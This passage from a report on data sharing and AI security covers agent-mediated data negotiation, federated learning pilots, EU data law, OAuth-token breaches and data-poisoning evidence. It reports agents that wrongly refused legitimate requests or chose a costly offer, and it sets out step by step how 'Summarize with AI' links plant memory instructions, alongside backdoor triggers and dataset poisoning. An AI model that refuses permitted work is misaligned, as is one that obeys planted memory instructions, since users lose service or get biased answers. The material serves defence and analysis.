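The Catena-X standards set out what members must check, so they are good evidence of how the exchange works. They include no figures on refused requests, disputes or false data, which makes them weak evidence of how well it works. A supplier that altered its records to hide a faulty batch could still pass all these checks.

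### AI agents that negotiate for data

Finding the right offer and meeting its terms takes specialist knowledge. Grunewald, Gentzen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval*, tested whether AI agents could do this for people who type what they want. They built a small data space with three providers, one customer and 30 datasets, which had different terms on location, price, purpose and type of customer. One agent searched the catalogues, compared the terms with the user's situation and told the connector what to negotiate. A second agent checked the deal and the result.

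In 600 runs, the agents completed 89% of the tasks. They succeeded in 98% of runs when the request used technical language, but only 72% when it was casual. Part of that gap arose because the test's scripted answers to the agents' questions were sometimes too vague. Nearly all the wrong decisions were refusals of legitimate requests. In one run, however, an agent chose a provider's €2,000 offer when a free one would have been enough.

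Another 600 runs tested rules about location. In 330 of them the request should have failed, either because the customer's location broke the rules of the provider being tested or because no provider had a suitable offer. The connectors blocked all 330 requests, but the checking agent wrongly approved three. It used the same language model as the agents it was checking, so it may make the same mistakes. The connectors verify signed credentials by fixed rules, which a language model's errors can't change.

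Banks that use such agents should therefore leave the final decision on access to the connector. This protects the provider only where a credential backs the contract term. An agent that misread a purpose clause in Catena-X could accept it on the company's behalf, and the negotiation would go through. The company might then breach a contract that none of its employees had read.

Grunewald and colleagues assumed that users and providers were honest, and they did not cover what happens to the data after the negotiation. They note that a malicious provider could hide instructions in its dataset descriptions, which the agents read. The experiment had only three providers, all run by the researchers, so it could not show how often such an attack would succeed.

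Agents can also query data where they are stored. In one design from the International Data Spaces Association, the connectors first agree on a contract. The agent then receives the address of the provider's server, an access token and the permitted uses, and sends its queries through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to data and tools. The customer's software must enforce the permitted uses, so the provider still has to trust the customer. Live queries avoid out-of-date copies but leave no time for anyone to examine the data before the agent acts on them.

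### Joint studies of tumours, drugs and payments

Some organisations compute a joint result instead of exchanging records. Teams whose projects succeed are more likely to publish, so the available reports are probably too favourable. The Swedish hospital pilot that ended after the data protection authority's assessment is one of the few known exceptions.

England's cancer registry and the US National Cancer Institute wanted to study childhood tumours, some of which affect fewer than two children in a million each year. In the pilot described in the Government Digital Service's *Using Privacy Enhancing Technologies to Enable International Data Sharing* (2025), each side runs approved queries on its own records. A trusted execution environment adds the totals together, so neither side sees the other's. The system then adds differential-privacy noise with $\varepsilon = 1$ to each combined total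 and hides any result below 5.

With only two parties, each side can subtract its own cases from the total, so only the noise hides the other's exact number. But noise of this strength would push a true count of 6 below 5, and so hide it, about 18% of the time. This most affects the rarest tumours, for which international data is most needed. Also, $\varepsilon = 1$ applies to each number separately, so the protection weakens as more queries count the same child, unless someone limits the total $\varepsilon$ across queries.

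The clearest gain so far is faster approval. The process took the English registry roughly two months, compared with more than a year in typical international projects. Other features of the pilot may have helped, since this only compares it with the usual experience. The researchers had not yet produced real statistics when the post appeared in October 2025, so it has no findings from the combined data. It also doesn't discuss false contributions. If one registry counted some patients twice, the other would see only the combined figure, which would be too high.

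In MELLODDY, a project that ran from 2019 to 2022 with a budget of about €18 million, ten drug companies worked together to train models that predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests. Heyndrickx and others reported in 2023 that the project used more than 2.6 billion confidential measurements on over 21 million molecules. The companies trained one part of a neural network together, using secure aggregation, while each kept the final layers for its own tests private.

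All ten companies ended up with better models than they had trained alone. The gains were largest for drug safety and for how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug, and they levelled off as the amount of data grew. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, because the data were real and the companies were competitors. But competitors might also have been tempted to take the shared model and send back slightly harmful updates. The comparison assumed that none did, and secure aggregation would have made such updates hard to detect.

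The FeTS study trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, using scans of 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents (Pati and others, 2022). Each site trained the model on its own scans and sent the model updates to a central server. Compared with a model trained on public scans of 231 patients, the shared model was 33% better at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons would target and 23% better at outlining the whole tumour. A large hospital with hundreds of scans of its own may have gained less. All the sites had to process and label their scans in the same way, which takes up specialists' time. Pati and others recognised poisoned updates as a threat, but the study relied mainly on trust between the sites.

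The evidence from finance is weaker. In Swift's trial, federated learning doubled the model's effectiveness at finding known frauds, but all the transactions were artificial. We can therefore learn little from it about how long banks would need to get approval to use real payments, or about what a dishonest member could do. In all four projects, the published results come from participants who were assumed to be honest, so they show that joint computation can work among partners who trust one another, but not how well it would work against an attacker.

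### The Data Act and the European Health Data Space

EU law provides some protections that connectors can't enforce. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products such as cars and machines the right to obtain the data those products generate and to have it passed on to another company. If a recipient uses data for an unauthorised purpose or discloses it unlawfully, the company that supplied it can demand that the recipient erase all copies and pay compensation. This rule covers data that a company must share by law. For a voluntary exchange, such as the one between the two banks, the contract remains the main protection.

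The Data Act also requires members of data spaces who offer data to others to describe a dataset's content, the restrictions on its use, how they collected it, and its quality and uncertainty. These descriptions should help a bank spot unsuitable data, but the provider writes them, and a dishonest provider can describe poisoned data in convincing detail. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting the Act's separate requirements for smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreements automatically. Companies that automate their data agreements therefore need to check which version of the Data Act is in force. This proposal is separate from the one that postponed parts of the AI Act in 2026.

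The European Health Data Space follows a stricter model. The regulation took effect in March 2025, but most of its rules on reusing health data for research and AI training apply only from March 2029. Hospitals and other holders will then have to make certain data available through public access bodies. A researcher or company will need a permit that names the purpose and must work inside a secure computing environment. Users may take out only results that contain no personal data, so they will have no copy of the records to misuse or fail to delete.

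This protects patients' privacy much better than a usage policy does, but it does less to ensure that the records are correct. The regulation provides for a quality label, which is compulsory for datasets collected with public funding and covers areas such as documentation, completeness and quality management. A hospital could fill in every part of the label truthfully without knowing that an insider had altered some diagnoses.

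## Reported attacks and surveys of organisations

The public record of attacks is bound to be incomplete, because some attacks, such as an insider altering a few diagnoses, may never be noticed. Companies have published detailed accounts of data theft through links between organisations. Accounts of manipulated data reaching an AI system are rarer, and most describe attempts but include no measurement of the effect on a model. Some widely repeated claims about poisoning are not supported by any documented case.

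### The Drift breach of 2025

Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat tool that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many companies connected Drift to Salesforce, the service where they keep customer records. The connection relies on an OAuth token, a string of characters that lets one program into an account on another service without a password. Anyone who copies the token can use it until it expires or someone revokes it.

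In 2025 an attacker stole these tokens and used them to copy the records of many companies at once:

1. From March to June, the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attacker downloaded files and added a guest user.
2. According to The Record, the attacker then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.
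3. Between 8 and 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the theft, add that the attacker searched the data for passwords and keys to other services.
4. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens.

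CyberScoop noted at the time that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account, or from there into Drift's cloud systems.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that had used Drift to let website visitors contact it, published a timeline of its case. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent the next few days learning how the account was organised and how large an export it would allow. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed these events from the remaining logs, but only after Salesforce and Salesloft alerted it on 23 August. It found 104 access tokens for its own services in the stolen text, replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

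The thief obtained anything that Cloudflare's customers had pasted into support requests, though those customers may never have heard of Drift. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, while a Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* said more than 700 were potentially affected. The true number probably lies between these figures, since the first counts only public admissions and the second counts possible victims.

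The attacker needed only the tokens and did not have to trick or alter Drift's AI model. Encryption and membership checks would not have helped either, because the tokens were valid and Salesforce had no reason to reject them. Larsen and colleagues and Cloudflare describe only how records were copied. But if a stolen token also allows changes, a thief could alter records that another company's AI system later learns from. A bank should therefore give each connected tool only the access it needs, and make that access read-only where possible.

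### A similar breach in 2026

In April 2026, attackers reached the internal systems of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, through an AI tool made by another company, Context.ai. The OECD's *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, records that developers of cryptocurrency projects replaced their access keys as a precaution.

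The Vercel breach used a similar method to the Drift breach. According to RH-ISAC's *Vercel Discloses Unauthorized Access to Internal Systems; ShinyHunters Claims Responsibility*, the attacker used an OAuth token hijacked from a Vercel employee and read settings that Vercel had not classed as sensitive. The breach mainly affected the credentials of a limited group of customers. A group called ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and allegedly offered the data for $2 million, but its offer is poor evidence of what was stolen because it was trying to make a sale.

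*Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach* (Apostol, 2026) reports that Vercel later found more compromised accounts, as well as a separate breach that seems unrelated to the AI tool. Early counts of victims can therefore be too low, and an investigation into one intrusion may uncover others.

### Recommendations planted in AI assistants

AI assistants such as Copilot and ChatGPT can store facts about a user and apply them in later conversations. In 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant recommendations for themselves in this memory, using buttons labelled "Summarize with AI":

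1. A company puts the button on its website, or sends the same link by email.
2. The link opens the reader's own assistant with a request already typed in.
3. The request asks for a summary of the page, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
4. If the assistant stores this, it may favour the company in later answers, when the reader has long forgotten the button.

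Over 60 days, the researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. All 31 were legitimate businesses, including health and financial services firms and a security vendor. Free tools for making such links are available online, so the companies needed no technical skill.

These figures count attempts, and Microsoft does not report how often an assistant stored the instruction or changed a recommendation because of it. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. However, the count covers only links in emails, so it probably misses many buttons on websites.

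The practice, which Microsoft calls poisoning, is closer to hiding instructions in a web page than to poisoning training data. Users can undo it by deleting the stored memory. A fraud investigator who clicks such a button on a data supplier's blog might later get answers that rely too heavily on that supplier. The bank can look for these links by searching its email for addresses of AI assistants combined with words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

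### Propaganda written for machines

The best-known attempt to influence what models learn is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read the sites, so the project suspected that they were aimed at the software that collects text for language models.

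Two tests of chatbots came to different conclusions about whether this works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Later that year, Alyukov and others tested four chatbots for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to websites linked to the Kremlin, usually with a warning that the information was disputed. These references tended to appear when reputable sources had hardly covered the topic.

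The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard picked claims that the network was promoting, and some of its prompts imitated people who wanted to spread them. NewsGuard's result shows that the chatbots could be misled, but it's a poor guide to what ordinary users see.

Neither test can establish that the network changed a model through its training data, because many chatbots search the web while answering. A chatbot that links to a Pravda article may have found it through that search. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to turn off search and compare models trained before and after the campaign. Laboratory experiments suggest that ordinary later training can remove much of a planted preference, so the campaign may affect search results more than it affects models.

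### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data openly to stop AI companies from using their work without permission. Nightshade, released by researchers at the University of Chicago in 2024, makes changes to an image that people barely notice but that can teach a model, for example, that a dog looks like a cat. Its makers counted 250,000 downloads in the first five days. Downloads do not measure how many treated images were published, collected by developers or missed by their filters. In 2025 another team presented LightShed, a program that recognised Nightshade images with more than 99% accuracy and could remove much of the protection.

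In January 2026 The Register reported on Poison Fountain, a project whose anonymous organisers ask website owners to feed faulty program code to the software that collects training data. The finding that 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor encouraged them. It probably does not apply to their project, because faulty code, like false medical claims, has no secret trigger and its effect has to outweigh that of a huge amount of sound material.

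So far, the activists may have mainly affected honest users of public data. A bank or hospital that collects material from the web now has to allow for the possibility that activists have damaged it on principle, without targeting that organisation.

### Cases in which manipulation left a trace

In a few older cases, the attack had a known effect. In 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately fed it abusive messages, and it began to post abuse. Microsoft withdrew it within a day. The effect was obvious because Tay publicly repeated what it had learned.

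PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists a 2020 incident involving a shared dataset. Security companies exchange samples of malicious software through VirusTotal and use them to improve their detectors. Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports about one family of ransomware. Someone had used a program to make many altered copies of one file and uploaded them within a short time. Some copies did not run, but detectors still assigned them to that family. This is good evidence that manipulated data entered an exchange between organisations, though nobody measured whether the data made any company's detector worse.

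Insiders have also interfered with training. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously disrupting the training of models in a research project. The case shows that the dishonest employee in the five-bank example is a realistic attacker, although ByteDance did not describe the disruption as data poisoning.

### What the agencies' statement rests on

In their joint guidance of March 2026, NCSC-NZ and its partners claim more than these cases show. They write that joint reporting has "confirmed that adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data". They almost certainly mean the NSA's *AI Data Security* of May 2025, to which they refer readers for more on the subject.

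The NSA writes that malicious actors use data poisoning, citing an academic survey of large AI models, NIST's taxonomy of attacks and a US government study of AI threats. For datasets collected from the web, it relies on an audit by Carlini and colleagues, who proved that poisoning was possible and cheap but found no attack in the dataset they could check most thoroughly. The NSA document's chapters on data suppliers and maliciously modified data name no victim, attacker or poisoned dataset. The agencies may know of secret cases, but the published documents support only the weaker claim that such attacks are practical.

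The guidance also cites 2025 research that found victims of poisoning. The first version of the guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), gave a percentage.

| Subject | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related data leaks | Around 65% of organisations | The majority of those surveyed |
| Direct breaches of AI systems | 13% of organisations | Several organisations |
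| Data poisoning | Around 25% of organisations | Several organisations |

The agencies removed all three percentages, so the change does not prove that they doubted the poisoning figure in particular. A separate summary of the update, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), doesn't mention the change. Neither version names the survey behind the 25%, but a survey published in September 2025 fits well.

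### One in four organisations

*The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) presents a survey of 3,001 people who work in information security, 2,000 in the UK and 1,001 in the US. The market research firm Censuswide conducted it for IO, formerly ISMS.online. Asked which types of security incident, if any, their business had experienced in the previous 12 months, 26% of respondents reported AI data poisoning.

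With so many respondents, chance alone would move the 26% figure by less than two percentage points. The bigger problem is that the question as printed does not define data poisoning, so a respondent might count an ordinary data error, a hidden instruction in an email or a warning from a security product. If only 1% of organisations had suffered an attack, but a quarter of the others reported one for such reasons, the result would still be about 26%.

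It is also hard to see how so many respondents could have known about poisoning. A company might find altered records in its logs, hear from a supplier or catch an employee. But backdoors are hard to find, even for specialists, and companies that only use other people's models have no training data of their own to inspect. Yet respondents reported poisoning much more often than ransomware, which 19% reported, although victims can hardly miss ransomware because it locks their files and demands money. In the same survey, 86% felt prepared to detect poisoning, defend against it and recover from it.

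Another answer allows a rough check of the survey's reliability. According to Muncaster, 71% of respondents, or about 2,130 people, said their organisation had been fined in the past year for a data breach or for violating data protection rules. Even if all 1,001 American respondents were among them, that would leave more than 1,100 British respondents whose organisations had been fined. The UK's data protection regulator normally issues no more than a few dozen fines a year. Some respondents may share an employer, and some may have counted penalties from other bodies, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Even more strangely, the share without a fine in 2024 was 0%.

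The sponsor, IO, also had an interest in an alarming result because it sells software that helps companies comply with security standards, including one for managing AI. Its press release (IO, 2025) was headlined "One in Four Organizations Fall Victim to AI Data Poisoning", which presents respondents' impressions as confirmed attacks. The survey is very weak evidence of how often poisoning happens, though it reasonably supports the claim that security staff worry about it.

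### What academic surveys found

Academic researchers survey fewer people but question them more carefully about what they know. In 2020 Kumar and others, mostly at Microsoft, interviewed staff at 28 organisations. The answers show how concerned and prepared the organisations were, not how often they were attacked. Respondents most often named poisoning as the attack that most threatened their business, and 25 of the organisations said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems.

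In a 2022 study, Bieringer and others interviewed 15 practitioners and found that people who build machine-learning systems often confuse attacks on the models with ordinary security problems, such as a server break-in. If specialists confuse the two, a general survey of security staff probably contains many mistaken reports of poisoning.

Grosse and others surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks they had experienced and attacks they feared. They found no characteristic of an organisation that predicted whether it had faced an attack. In a later survey of 271 practitioners, published in 2024, they compared the conditions assumed in research with those in real companies. All the main types of attack that researchers study were possible in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more information and access than they would in reality.

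The same group also compiled a database of 32 AI security incidents of all kinds, drawn from earlier reports and its own inquiries. In IO's survey, the 26% who reported poisoning within a single year amount to about 780 respondents. A public database misses many attacks, but if hundreds of companies had recognised a poisoning attack, researchers should have been able to document more than a few.

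None of these studies gives a reliable rate either, because they relied on volunteers and small samples. A better survey would let people answer that they don't know, and would ask those who report an attack what they found and how they found it. Many people would probably answer that they don't know. *A third of European organisations don't know if they've been hit* (Alsop, 2026) describes a poll by ISACA, a professional association, in which 35% could not say whether an AI-powered cyberattack had hit their organisation. That question was about attackers who use AI, and poisoning should be even harder to recognise.

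### Why poisoning goes unreported

The Drift breach became public partly because the theft left traces. Login records showed when the attacker entered, and Salesloft could work out which customers its tokens belonged to. By contrast, a poisoned dataset may have arrived from an authorised member through the normal channel, with a valid signature. If the fraud model later approves some bad payments, its operators may blame a change in customers' behaviour or an honest labelling mistake. If the banks used secure aggregation, they can't see which member sent the harmful update.

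A bank that finds an attack has reasons not to disclose it. Announcing the attack could worry customers, lead to claims from partners and reveal to criminals which payments get through. The bank may also have no legal duty to report it. Data protection law often requires companies to report stolen personal data, but an attacker can poison a model with invented payments that involve no real person.

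Confidential reporting could remove some of these obstacles. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields about what would most improve AI security. The experts ranked trusted systems for sharing threats, incidents and lessons second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Several members of the team disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, though these companies would profit more directly from other recommendations, such as security testing and audits. The ranking is expert opinion and does not show that sharing would prevent attacks.

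Some industry groups already circulate warnings among their members, including RH-ISAC for shops and hotels and FS-ISAC for financial companies. In 2024 MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, started a scheme in which companies exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents. NCSC-NZ advises organisations to make sure suppliers report incidents as soon as they discover them. The five banks could write this requirement into their contract.

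Sharing reports of attacks could be especially useful against backdoors, because they are much easier to detect once someone knows the trigger. If one bank reported a combination of amount and account type that made its model approve any payment, other banks could test their own models the same day. Publishing the trigger would help criminals as much as banks, which is a strong argument for keeping such reports confidential. A useful report would also identify the dataset or model by its hash, so others could check whether they had used the same file.

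A reporting scheme can collect only what people have noticed, so it should also accept near misses, such as a file that failed its hash check or a supplier that could not explain a batch of strange labels. Since 1976, US pilots have reported near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA. The operator of an AI scheme would have to check reports before passing them on, because a member could submit a false one to make a competitor's data look unsafe.
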